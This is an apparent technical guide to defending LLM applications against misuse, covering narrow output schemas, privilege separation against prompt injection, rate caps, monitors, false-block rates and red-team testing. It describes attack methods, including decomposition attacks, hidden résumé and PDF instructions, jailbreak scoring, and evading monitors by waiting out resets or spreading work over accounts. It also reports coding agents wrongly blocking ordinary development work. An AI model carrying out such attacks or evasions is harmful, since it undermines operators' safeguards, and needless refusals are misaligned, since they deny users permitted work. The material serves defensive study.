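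The third stage also makes the tool much harder to misuse. The second stage would accept a motor's torque in the eight-digit field meant for an order number. The third stage rejects the torque unless its digits happen to match one of the customer's own orders.

### What a narrow schema prevents

People can use any application built on a general model as a free general assistant, whatever its intended purpose. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a corporate travel assistant whose user keeps asking for a phishing email, supposedly for security testing. If the assistant could return only a destination, a date and a fare class, its output would have no field for the email.

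The same restriction makes the tool unattractive for decomposition attacks. A robot builder who asks the order desk how to calibrate a distance sensor gets only "other", "none" and "unknown". The builder can still get the explanation from another service, so the schema protects this application from misuse but may not stop the project. It also doesn't help when the attacker wants something the application normally outputs, such as a torque figure from a part finder.

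A narrow schema also limits what a malicious document can do. If a customer attaches a PDF with a hidden instruction to refund every order, the model that reads the PDF may follow it, but the model can pass only a category, an order number and a status to the next program, not the instruction itself.

### How much information an answer can carry

A field with *M* permitted values can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Over *k* calls, the maximum is *k* log<sub>2</sub> *M*, so a rate limit also caps how much information an account can extract in a day. The table compares some common fields.

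| Field | Permitted values | Bits per call | Bits in 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One of four categories | 4 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 | 3,459 |
| Eight-digit number | 100 million | 26.6 | 26,575 |
| 200 printable characters | 95<sup>200</sup> | about 1,300 | about 1.3 million |

The last row counts the 95 printable characters of basic English text, each of which carries up to 6.6 bits. A four-value field can carry 2,000 bits in 1,000 calls, enough for about 300 of these characters. A 200-character free-text field can carry two thirds as much in one call.

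For the order desk, the checks on types and values leave about 1.6 billion possible answers, or 30.6 bits. If a customer has three orders and the application checks who owns the order, the number field has four possible values, including "none", and the whole answer can carry 6 bits. Checking the status against company records removes another 2 bits, because the order then determines the status. These business rules remove far more capacity than any type check could without making the tool useless.

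These are upper limits, because an attacker can use the full capacity only by getting the model to encode other information in the fields, and the model may refuse or make errors. But 4 bits are enough to choose one motor from a list of 16, so a determined robot builder could in principle get that answer in a single call. A set of instructions 3,000 characters long would need about 4,900 calls without compression. A narrow schema therefore makes long texts hard to extract but does little to protect a single short fact.

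### Measuring harmful information

Capacity treats all information alike, whether it is harmful or not. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure that counts only information that helps the attacker answer a forbidden question. They call it impermissible information leakage:

IIL = *p*<sub>after</sub> × log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>).

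Here *p*<sub>before</sub> is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before using the model, and *p*<sub>after</sub> is their confidence afterwards. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. An attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% gains 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts for only 0.03 bits, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

The measure ignores answers that make the attacker more confident of something harmless. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, would count them too. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a provider has no reason to prevent such answers.

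They used the measure to compare decomposition with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. A small model split up 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking and put the parts to a larger model, while guard models checked the requests to the larger model and its answers. Decomposition gave the attacker more information than PAIR did, even when the larger model had been through training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The models date from 2024, but the measure can be applied to any model.

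A defence can aim to keep the expected leakage from each interaction below a limit ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage over *k* separate interactions is then at most *k*ε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. If that term is zero, ten answers that each leak up to 0.2 bits can together leak up to 2 bits, which is enough for an attacker to go from guessing blindly among four options to knowing the right one.

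An output schema limits the expected leakage to an attacker who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Over *k* calls, it can't exceed the capacity of the answers, which is *k* log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits if each call has *M* possible answers. Calculating this limit doesn't require a term for dependence between answers or a list of forbidden questions. However, the limit is very loose, because most of what the order desk returns is harmless information about orders.

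Tightening ε reduces what honest users can learn. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a user's expected gain from an answer is at most ε plus two amounts. The first is the part of the user's question that an answer to the forbidden question would leave open. The second is how much the reply supports harmless conclusions about the forbidden question. If a student wants exactly the same information as the robot builder, the first amount is zero and the second is usually small, so the student can learn little more than ε.

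Strict output limits work well for narrow applications such as an order desk. A customer asking about a late delivery needs only a few bits of information, which the limits permit, and the status of an order has almost nothing to do with building robots. Hardly anyone with a legitimate reason to use the order desk needs more.

### A reader without privileges

Capacity matters most when one model's output becomes another model's input. For example, an agent that can issue refunds and has to read customers' emails is exposed to prompt injection if it reads them directly.

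In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing work between a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how they can work together without the privileged model seeing the text. For example, when the quarantined model finds an email address, a program stores it under a label. The privileged model can then tell the program to send a message to the address with that label, and the program fills in the address when it sends the message.

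This works only if the privileged model can choose its next step without knowing the contents. A refund agent, for example, needs to know whether a customer is reporting a fault or a late delivery. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows through whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer has checked in advance. It also allows short lists of these values, but not free text.

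They built three agents this way and compared them with ordinary versions. The table shows how often each agent completed its task when it was not under attack, and how often attacks succeeded.

| Agent | What the quarantined model passes on | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
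| Meeting scheduling | Times chosen from a fixed list | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Type of bug, files and line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Each test used a single fixed attack text, so the zeros are only modest evidence by themselves. The stronger argument is that an injected sentence has no way to reach the privileged model. The shopping and scheduling agents succeeded as often as before, because scores and times contain most of what they need from the text. The bug fixer lost a third of its successes, because a bug report explains in words what goes wrong and when, and a category and a line number leave much of that out.

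*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that restricts outputs even further. A temporary model reads a web page and may return only one of three words, so the page can influence the main agent by at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, per call. This bound assumes that the timing of the reply and any failures carry no extra information, and that the main agent never opens the page itself.

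*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data with its source, its type and who may read it. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false values to choices from a list to free text, which has no limit. An operator can then set a rule, enforced by software, that lets an important action depend on a true-or-false answer extracted from an untrusted email but not on free text from it.

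The ranking suggests limiting the range of the whole numbers that Jacob and colleagues permit, because a whole number with no upper limit can encode a text of any length. A privileged model is unlikely to decode a huge number and obey it, but another program could use the number to smuggle out private data. A range such as 0 to 10 prevents this and still suits an agent that only needs a score.

Some designs fix the whole plan before any model reads untrusted text. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the text can then affect the run only through the values the plan computes with. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that this works less well for long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep looking at results and revising its approach.

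Even a fixed plan can leak secrets through its error messages. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses a plan in which a quarantined model reads a user's private notes together with an attacker's email, then drafts a reply to the attacker. A monitor refuses to send the reply, but an attacker who can see the refused request and its contents still learns something about the notes. Showing only which tool the monitor blocked is harmless. The order desk's error messages should likewise state that a check failed without repeating the rejected value.

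### Valid answers that are false or harmful

A schema controls the form of an answer, but an attacker may need only a false value in the correct form. The clearest evidence comes from the job site Indeed, where some applicants hide instructions to AI systems in their résumés in tiny white letters. Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, tested how well such instructions work on a system that may return only a score from 0 to 4 for each job requirement. Indeed enforced the schema, so an attack could succeed only by changing a score.

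Akdemir and Levy tried ten hidden texts on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompt and output format. Each test covered a set of 50 applications, and an attack counted as successful if it made scores of zero significantly rarer across the set. Attacks succeeded in 52.1% of the tests on GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.8% on o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. On four of the five models, the best prompt for that model stopped every attack. The most effective prompts told the model that the résumé contained an attack, but Akdemir and Levy did not establish how such warnings affect the rest of the output.

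Jacob and colleagues accept the same limitation. Their shopping agent uses the median of the review scores, so one dishonest review has little effect, but a seller who writes most of the reviews can still choose the score. Validation can't prevent this, because a score of 9 out of 10 is permitted whether or not the product deserves it.

Models also return wrong values when no one is attacking them. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, the best models filled in the correct value 83.0% of the time when the source was text, 67.2% when it was an image and 23.7% when it was audio. An operator who monitors only the share of answers with a valid structure will miss most of these errors. When a wrong value could do damage, the application should compare it with its own records or ask a person to confirm it. A $50 refund to someone whose parcel arrived safely is harder to catch than a $5,000 refund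 on a $50 order.

Free-text fields let through the arbitrary text that the schema was meant to block. Developers often add a field called "reason" or "summary" to help the staff who read the answers. A schema with three strict fields and one 200-character summary has a capacity of over 1,300 bits, nearly all of it in the summary. If another model reads the summary, an instruction hidden in a customer's email can reach that model through it. The application can drop the field before passing the answer on, show it only to staff, or send it to a guard that judges content.

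Open-ended chat can't be restricted this way. A student who asks why a motor keeps stalling needs an explanation, which can't be picked from a list of permitted values. Putting the explanation in a JSON object with a single text field makes the output valid but doesn't restrict what the text says. An operator can still separate the order desk and the part finder from the chat and give each its own schema, but the chat needs other controls.

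### Which schemas work, and how fast

Software for constrained decoding doesn't support every schema. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 real schemas and tested how often each program produced a valid answer. The next table shows results for four of their collections, including schemas that a program refused to process.

| Method | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
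|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | Under 1% supported | Under 1% supported |

The programs in the first five rows all used the same small Llama model, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from OpenAI's and Google's own models. The two companies' figures are low mostly because their services rejected schemas with features they didn't support. When OpenAI's service accepted a schema, at least 92% of its answers in these collections were valid. Clearly rejecting a schema is safer than accepting it and failing to enforce it, because the developer learns of the problem before launch. These results date from early 2025, and the programs have probably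 improved since.

Coverage is hardly a problem for the order desk, since its three short fields need only basic schema features. Developers with a complicated schema can often simplify it for constrained decoding and check the remaining rules during validation. Schemas supplied by untrusted callers are an attack surface, so the application should define its own.

Building the mask takes time because vocabularies are large. Llama 3 has 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has 262,000, and a simple checker tests every one at every step (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*). In Geng and colleagues' main speed test, generation took about 15 to 17 milliseconds per token with the model alone, 27 to 30 with Llamacpp and 30 to 47 with Outlines. Outlines also needed three to eight seconds to prepare a typical new schema.

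Guidance needed only 6 to 9 milliseconds, which made it faster than the model alone. It saves time by skipping steps that the schema already determines. Once the order desk has started its answer, for example, the software can insert the name of the first field without running the model. Li and colleagues have since found a way to do most of the checking in advance, which makes masks for JSON up to 30 times faster to compute than earlier methods. The whole system then runs almost as fast as unconstrained writing. The preparation can take a long time for complicated grammars, but an operator who uses one schema for months has to do it only once.

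### Whether fixed formats make answers worse

Researchers have disagreed about whether a fixed format makes a model less accurate. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. A model that writes JSON may do worse than one that answers freely because of the instructions in its prompt, because the format leaves no room for reasoning, or because of the mask that blocks tokens that would break the format.

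In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from that of enforcing it with a mask during constrained decoding. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, including JSON. In a comparison using the same prompts, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the format request.

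Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no performance when Lee and colleagues asked for a particular format. Masks that enforced JSON also did little harm. But GPT-5.4 nano did much worse with masks for other formats, and its mathematics score fell by 59 points with the XML mask. An operator should therefore test the combination of model and format it plans to use, even if the model and the format each work well separately.

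Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that a mask can't reduce accuracy if the model has finished its reasoning and the correct answer is one particular string that the schema permits. If the model would have written that string with probability *P*, constrained decoding makes that probability *P*/*Z*\*, where *Z*\* is the product of the *Z* values at each step. No *Z* is greater than one, so *P*/*Z*\* is at least *P*.

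In one experiment, models had to join the last letters of several names. They reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer from the same reasoning, both with and without a mask. The mask improved accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six models shown. Part of this gain comes from making unreadable answers readable, which is what an application needs.

Ray's results for very small models are much less encouraging. On a set of simple puzzles, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Answers that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. In a separate test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters converted requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when a mask enforced it. Every answer was valid in both cases. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such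 as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

The calendar result doesn't necessarily contradict the proof, because JSON doesn't meet the proof's conditions exactly. A program will accept the same calendar entry with different spacing or with its fields in a different order. If the mask permits only one arrangement and the model would have chosen another, the model has to continue from text it was unlikely to write, and a small model may do this poorly. This may explain the wrong durations, though a fault in the particular combination of model and software is also possible. One of Ray's other small models became more accurate with a schema, so the effect isn't universal even among small models.

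Whatever the cause, the remedy is for the model to reason freely first and put only its conclusion into the fixed format. Lee and colleagues found that this recovers most of the lost accuracy in open models, whether the formatting happens in a second call or after hidden reasoning. Ray found no loss on the calendar task when a program reformatted the model's unconstrained answer.

Having the model reason before it answers takes extra time and tokens, and it produces free text that could contain anything an attacker has got the model to write. Some developers put this reasoning in the JSON itself, in a field before the answer. That helps accuracy, but the application must delete the field before it releases the answer or passes it to a model with privileges.

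## Combining the controls and testing whether they work

How tightly an operator can set these controls depends mainly on how much normal use differs from misuse. The table gives plausible starting values for two invented deployments near opposite ends of the range. The first is the order desk, which serves 5,000 customers a day, and the second is a general coding agent that reads repositories, edits files and runs commands for 1,000 developers.

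| Setting | Order desk | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Bucket of 10 messages, refilled by one every two minutes; 40 a day | Bucket of 30 user requests, refilled by one a minute; 5,000 model calls a day |
| Tokens and spending | At most 80,000 tokens of customer text a day, which follows from the other caps | 300,000 tokens a minute per developer; alert at $30 a day, pause at $150 |
| Length | 2,000 tokens of customer text per conversation | 260,000 tokens, then a summary with the rules added again |
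| Turns | 15 messages | No cap; the agent checks in after 200 tool calls on one request |
| Output | Three fields, checked against company records | Free text and code; a schema for tool calls, and approval for risky ones |
| Attempt budget | Five order numbers a day that are not the customer's own | Three sessions in 30 days that a second monitor confirms as suspicious |
| At the limit | Staff take over | Slower service, then approval of each risky action, then human review |

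### Why the order desk can have tight limits

Suppose the company's logs show that 99.9% of customers send at most 20 messages a day, and that 99.9% of conversations have at most 12 messages and 1,500 tokens. The caps are somewhat higher, so only a few customers a day will reach one, and staff can take over those conversations.

Misuse needs far more messages. Each answer to a customer with three orders can carry 4 bits, as calculated earlier, so the daily cap of 40 answers allows about 24 characters of text. A long set of instructions needs 4,900 answers, which would take 123 days. In the inequality used earlier to choose a cap, *h* is 20 messages and *a* is 4,900, so a cap of 40 fits easily between them.

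An attacker with 123 accounts could finish in a day, but every account would need three real orders. An answer to a customer with no orders carries only 2 bits.

The order desk therefore doesn't need a monitor that compares sessions, and the company can delete conversations early. The desk's attempt budget guards against a different risk, someone trying order numbers one after another to find out which exist.

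### Why the coding agent can't

*TraceLab* (2026) measured real use of coding agents. An average session has more than nine user requests, and one session in a hundred has about 137 or more. For each request, the agent calls the model about eight times and uses tools about 11 times. If long sessions keep the same proportions, a session of 137 requests involves about 1,100 model calls and 1,500 tool calls.

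The split-up agent tasks described earlier have three to nine subtasks, so at eight model calls per subtask they need 24 to 72 calls. Here *a* is 24 and *h* is at least 1,100, so no cap can separate them. A cap of 20 calls would stop the shortest attack, but it would also stop an ordinary developer during the third request of the day.

Limits designed for chat fail for the same reason. *CacheWise* (2026) found that coding agents take orders of magnitude more turns than other uses of language models. If the server doesn't reuse earlier processing, their ratio of input to output tokens is also about 21 times that of a chatbot.

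The caps in the table are therefore meant to stop runaway programs and stolen keys. Anthropic reports that companies using its coding agent spend about $13 per developer per active day, and that 90% of users stay below $30. With 1,000 developers at work, an alert at $30 could go off about 100 times a day, so $30 is too low for a hard stop. An earlier version of the same guidance, *Manage costs effectively*, gave an average of $6, with 90% of users below $12. A hard stop set at $12 then would now interrupt an average day's work.

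Shared allowances also need a limit for each user. *How to Track Claude Code Usage, Costs, and Token Limits* lists per-user allowances, which it attributes to Anthropic. They range from 200,000–300,000 tokens a minute in the smallest teams to 10,000–15,000 in companies with more than 500 users. For 1,000 developers, the lower range gives a shared pool of 10–15 million tokens a minute, and one stolen account could use nearly all of it at night. The limit in the table of 300,000 tokens a minute per user prevents this and still lets one developer work quickly while others are idle.

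Time windows are also harder to choose. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed 35,037 coding-agent sessions from one 24-hour period and found that sessions spend far more time idle than working, and that users can resume them after long pauses. If a counter or monitor resets after an hour without activity, an attacker can clear it by waiting an hour. The operator should count use per account and keep the monitor's record for as long as the user can resume the session.

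The application can restrict what the agent does with its tools, even though no schema can restrict the code a developer asks for. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope before it runs. The application should deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous or risky ones until a person reviews them, and stop if the review system is down. It should also keep the agent inside file and network boundaries that don't depend on the model.

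Approving tool calls takes attention. If 2% of calls need approval, an average session of about 100 calls produces two requests. At 10%, it produces ten, and people will probably start approving them without reading them.

These rules limit direct damage to other systems, but an attacker can still copy harmless-looking code out of the repository and assemble it elsewhere. The agent's monitor is the only defence against that. Suppose a second monitor wrongly confirms one harmless session in 1,000 as misuse, and each developer has 100 sessions a month. If the errors are independent, about two of the 1,000 developers a year will use up the attempt budget of three sessions because of these errors. That is few enough for a person to review each case properly.

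### How false blocks add up

Suppose that 2% of a service's harmless requests ask for something that could also be a piece of a harmful task. The guard wrongly blocks 1% of these requests and 0.5% of the rest, which are the highest rates that Sun and colleagues accepted in a usable defence. Their formula for the overall false block rate is a weighted average:

β = π × *M* + (1 − π) × *B*,

where π is the share of harmless requests that resemble pieces of harmful tasks, *M* is the false block rate for those, and *B* is the rate for all others. Here β is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or 0.51%. A service with 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly block about 51,000 of them.

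About 49,000 of those blocks fall on requests unrelated to any harmful task. Halving *M* would save only 1,000 blocks a day, while cutting *B* to 0.05% would bring the total down to 6,900. Such a reduction is possible for at least one kind of guard. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's weapons guards refused 0.38% of real traffic, compared with 0.05% for the version with a probe. On 10 million requests, those rates would produce 38,000 and 5,000 refusals, some of them presumably correct.

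False blocks are a bigger problem for agents, because one blocked call can interrupt a whole session. An average session makes about 72 model calls. If the guard checks every call and its errors are independent, a false block rate of 0.51% would interrupt 31% of average sessions and nearly all sessions of 1,100 calls. A rate of 0.05% would still interrupt 3.5% of average sessions and 42% of the long ones. Real errors cluster on certain topics, so they would affect fewer developers, but each of them more often.

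When controls are combined, the total false block rate is also close to the sum of their individual rates. If usage caps wrongly stop 0.1% of requests, a length cap 0.2% and the guard 0.51%, together they can wrongly stop up to 0.81%, even though each rate looks acceptable on its own.

### Delays, error messages and appeals

A delay does less harm to a legitimate user than a refusal. The coding agent can hold a suspicious tool call for a minute while a better monitor reads the session, and the developer may not notice. Even a short delay can do harm when a request is urgent, so the application should show the reason for the wait.

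Another option is to answer with a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for its GPT-5.3-Codex model, describes sending suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, notifying the user and recording which model answered. This limits an attacker to the weaker model's help, while letting a legitimate developer keep working, though perhaps with worse code. OpenAI also planned to apply most of these checks to single requests instead of whole accounts, so that one false alarm would affect less of a person's work.

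The error message matters because it helps the user decide what to do next. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent about new settings for git hooks, small programs that run when a developer saves code. The agent refused, cited the cybersecurity policy and linked to a form for people with a professional need. This was more useful than a general error because rephrasing the question or waiting an hour probably wouldn't have helped.

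When a request exceeds a rate or length limit, the error message should give the limit and the time or size at which the request would succeed, because attackers can discover these numbers anyway by counting. When a guard blocks a request, the message should include the policy's name and how to appeal, but leave out the score and the words that caused the block, since these would help an attacker revise the request. A separate error code for these blocks also helps a customer's software tell them from rate limits and avoid resending the request automatically. OpenAI returns such a code for its cybersecurity policy.

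Reviewing appeals takes staff time. If one false block in 50 leads to an appeal, 51,000 false blocks a day produce about 1,020 appeals. At five minutes each, these take 85 hours to review, or a day's work for about 11 people. With 6,900 false blocks a day, reviewing the appeals takes less than 12 hours.

Appeals to the large providers are slow compared with a developer's deadlines. OpenAI tells users to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days for its *Cyber Verification Program*, which reduces blocking for approved security professionals. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of the program's three tiers. Services that take this long to respond should keep the rest of the account working.

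### A test procedure

An operator should test the settings before launch and again after any change to the model, the guard or the caps:

1. Choose complete harmful tasks, each with a clear check of success. For the coding agent, the check could be a program that tests whether the forbidden software works.
2. Measure what a weak, unguarded model can do alone, and then what an attacker can do with the strong model when none of the application's controls are on.
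3. Turn on each control by itself, then all of them together.
4. Repeat each test with one, ten and 100 attempts per request, within one conversation, over several sessions and over several accounts.
5. Ask legitimate users who need the same capabilities to do their normal work under the same settings.

With four controls, the third step needs six configurations, including one without controls. The fourth step multiplies these by nine, giving 54 combinations, or 2,700 runs with 50 tasks. An operator can skip some combinations, such as those that test a length cap across several accounts.

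The controls need to be tested together because their separate results don't predict how many attacks they will stop in combination. If two controls each stop half of all attacks, the pair may stop anything from half to all of them. Controls that classify text tend to miss the same attacks, because a request that one classifies as harmless will often pass the others too.

Comparing results with the first baseline gives the misuse uplift defined earlier. Every attack should get the same number of calls, as in the biology test by Brown and colleagues. The results should include the whole curve of attack success against number of calls, as He and colleagues recommend.

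The guidelines in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) require testers to know how the controls work and to have at least the resources of a real attacker, including the internet and other AI models. Testers may reword a request or break it into parts. They should earn a bonus for getting past the controls and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the product to pass.

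Evaluators also need a standard to compare answers with. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from the same model without safeguards. They also recorded how long testers took. Testers found four attacks on the older guards that worked on all eight target questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the first exchange guard took 100 hours. A single attack is weak evidence, but hours are easier than percentages to relate to the effort an attacker would be willing to make.

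For agents, the timing of a flag matters as much as its accuracy. Pramod and colleagues count a detection as timely only if the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In one of their examples, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An ordinary test would count a flag at message 71 as a detection, even though it comes after the data has been sent. The median window between commitment and completion is ten messages for split-up tasks and two for prompt injection.

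The test also needs the people in the fifth step. Without them, according to Sun and colleagues, a fall in attack success may only mean that the service now refuses everyone who asks for a capability. They add that a report should specify which requests the monitor groups together, why that grouping should match the people who pool the answers, and what happens after a block. The operator should choose thresholds on one set of tasks and keep them fixed for the final test on another, even if the false block rate then turns out too high.

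Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If attackers fail on all 50 tasks, their true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the 3/*n* rule given earlier. Measuring a false block rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 19,000 harmless requests.

### How attempts and scoring change the result

In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how easily a test like this can mislead. They sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each, without any jailbreak and at a common default setting for randomness. A request counted as a success if any of the 100 answers passed. The success rate depended on who or what judged the answers:

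| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model that checks for specific, convincing help | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

The first judge counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is nonsense. It would also count every answer from the order desk, because "other", "none" and "unknown" contain no such phrase. With a single answer per request, all three automated judges had given this model 0%. Repetition therefore did increase the rate of successful attacks, but only by about half as much as the first judge's score indicates.

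The choice of judge also changed which attack looked strongest. Translating requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% under the phrase search and 2.7% under the language-model judge. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. But the classifier was stricter on an attack based on fictional scenes, which had a success rate of zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the language-model judge.

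In another experiment, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the fictional scenes. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five answers, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional scenes rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

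Judging errors also build up over attempts. Suppose every attack fails but the judge wrongly marks 1% of answers as successes. If its errors are independent, the measured success rate will be 9.6% for ten attempts, 39.5% for 50 and 63% for 100. An operator comparing budgets of ten and 100 attempts would conclude that the tighter budget prevents most attacks, even though every attack fails under both. A person should therefore check a sample of the reported successes, especially in runs with many attempts.

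These experiments used three small open models, two of them years old, and Nguyen and colleagues did not validate their language-model judge, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current services. The simple remedy is still to send the unmodified request as many times as the attack is allowed and to score both with the same judge.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

A success rate alone doesn't show whether a service is safe enough to run. Clymer and colleagues describe how an imaginary developer could use the rate in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a chosen threshold. Their example covers large-scale harm by novices who each have less than $30,000 and spend at least two weeks on an attempt.

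The central idea is that safeguards slow attackers down, and that attackers give up. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers they get against the hours they spend. The developer measures the delay from account bans separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty. A second team measures this penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.

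The expected damage in a year is then

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. Safeguards delay progress. If a user of an unguarded model would make *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* answers past the safeguards takes an extra time *E*(*r*), then

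*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker reaches the same point later. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk if nobody had released it.

Suppose ten people a year attempt something that would cause $10 million of damage. Half give up after 30 days and half after 90. With an unguarded model, they make two requests a day, and their chance of success is zero for the first 20 days, 2% at day 30, and rises evenly to 10% at day 90. Tests show that getting each answer past the safeguards takes half a day, and that every fourth answer leads to the loss of an account that takes two days to replace, so evasion adds an average of one day per request. In 90 days, an attacker facing the safeguards gets 60 answers, the number they would have by day 30 with the unguarded model.

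| Situation | Success within 30 days | Success within 90 days | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 1% | $0.5 million |
| Unguarded model | 2% | 10% | $6 million |
| Guarded model, two days to replace an account | 0% | 2% | $1 million |
| Guarded model, new accounts available at once | 0% | 4% | $2 million |

The uplift is $0.5 million in the third row and $1.5 million in the fourth. If the developer's threshold is $1 million, the decision depends on how quickly an attacker can get a new account, even though the guard is equally good in both rows.

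When a task is made up of common questions, the pieces pass the guard immediately and cause no bans. *E*(*r*) is then close to zero, and the same calculation puts the risk back at nearly $6 million. The developer will find this out only if the testers are allowed to split up the requests.

Safeguards can also fail after release, when many more people look for jailbreaks and share them. The hypothetical developer keeps testers working, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the model and guards on newly found attacks. To test this patching, the developer makes several variants of a working jailbreak and gives each to a different tester.

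Clymer and colleagues then simulated the worst case, in which a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example values, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time for the rest of the project. A promise to repair or restrict the service within one month would therefore be enough, but a month would be much too long for harm that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues say their method also works poorly for harm that needs only a few requests.

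Most of the inputs are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model. I trust it more for comparing two settings than for its dollar figure, because many of the errors affect both settings alike.

### Signs that a limit is failing or too tight

Test results go out of date as users, models and attacks change, so operators should track the same measurements each week and compare them by product, language and type of user.

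| Sign in operation | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A test attack that used to fail now succeeds | The control is failing | Recent changes to the model, guard or software |
| Flags fall sharply while traffic stays the same | The guard is failing, or attackers have adapted | Unreadable verdicts, skipped files, a sample of unflagged sessions |
| Many accounts stay just below a cap | Somebody is spreading work over accounts | Shared payment methods, timing and similar text |
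| New accounts appear soon after bans | Bans cost the attacker too little | The price and delay of getting a new account |
| First flags come after the harmful action | The monitor is too slow | Whether risky actions wait for its verdict |
| Reviewers uphold many appeals | The control is too tight | The threshold, and the topics of the upheld appeals |
| Blocks concentrate in one group, language or subject | The control is too tight for that group | False block rates for each group |
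| More long-standing users reach a cap each month | Normal use has grown | Fresh logs of legitimate use |
| Users split documents or resend requests after a block | The cap or message doesn't fit their work | The length cap and the wording of the error |

Complaints can reveal a badly set guard within weeks. SC Media reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about Anthropic's coding agent blocking apparently harmless work, after a change to the guard that came with Claude Opus 4.7. The cases included ordinary software development, structural biology and prompts in Russian. it-daily's *False Positives* describes a similar pattern with Claude Fable 5. Developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, and routine programming words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could cause a block. An average false block rate would hide such a problem, because most users never write code of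 that kind.

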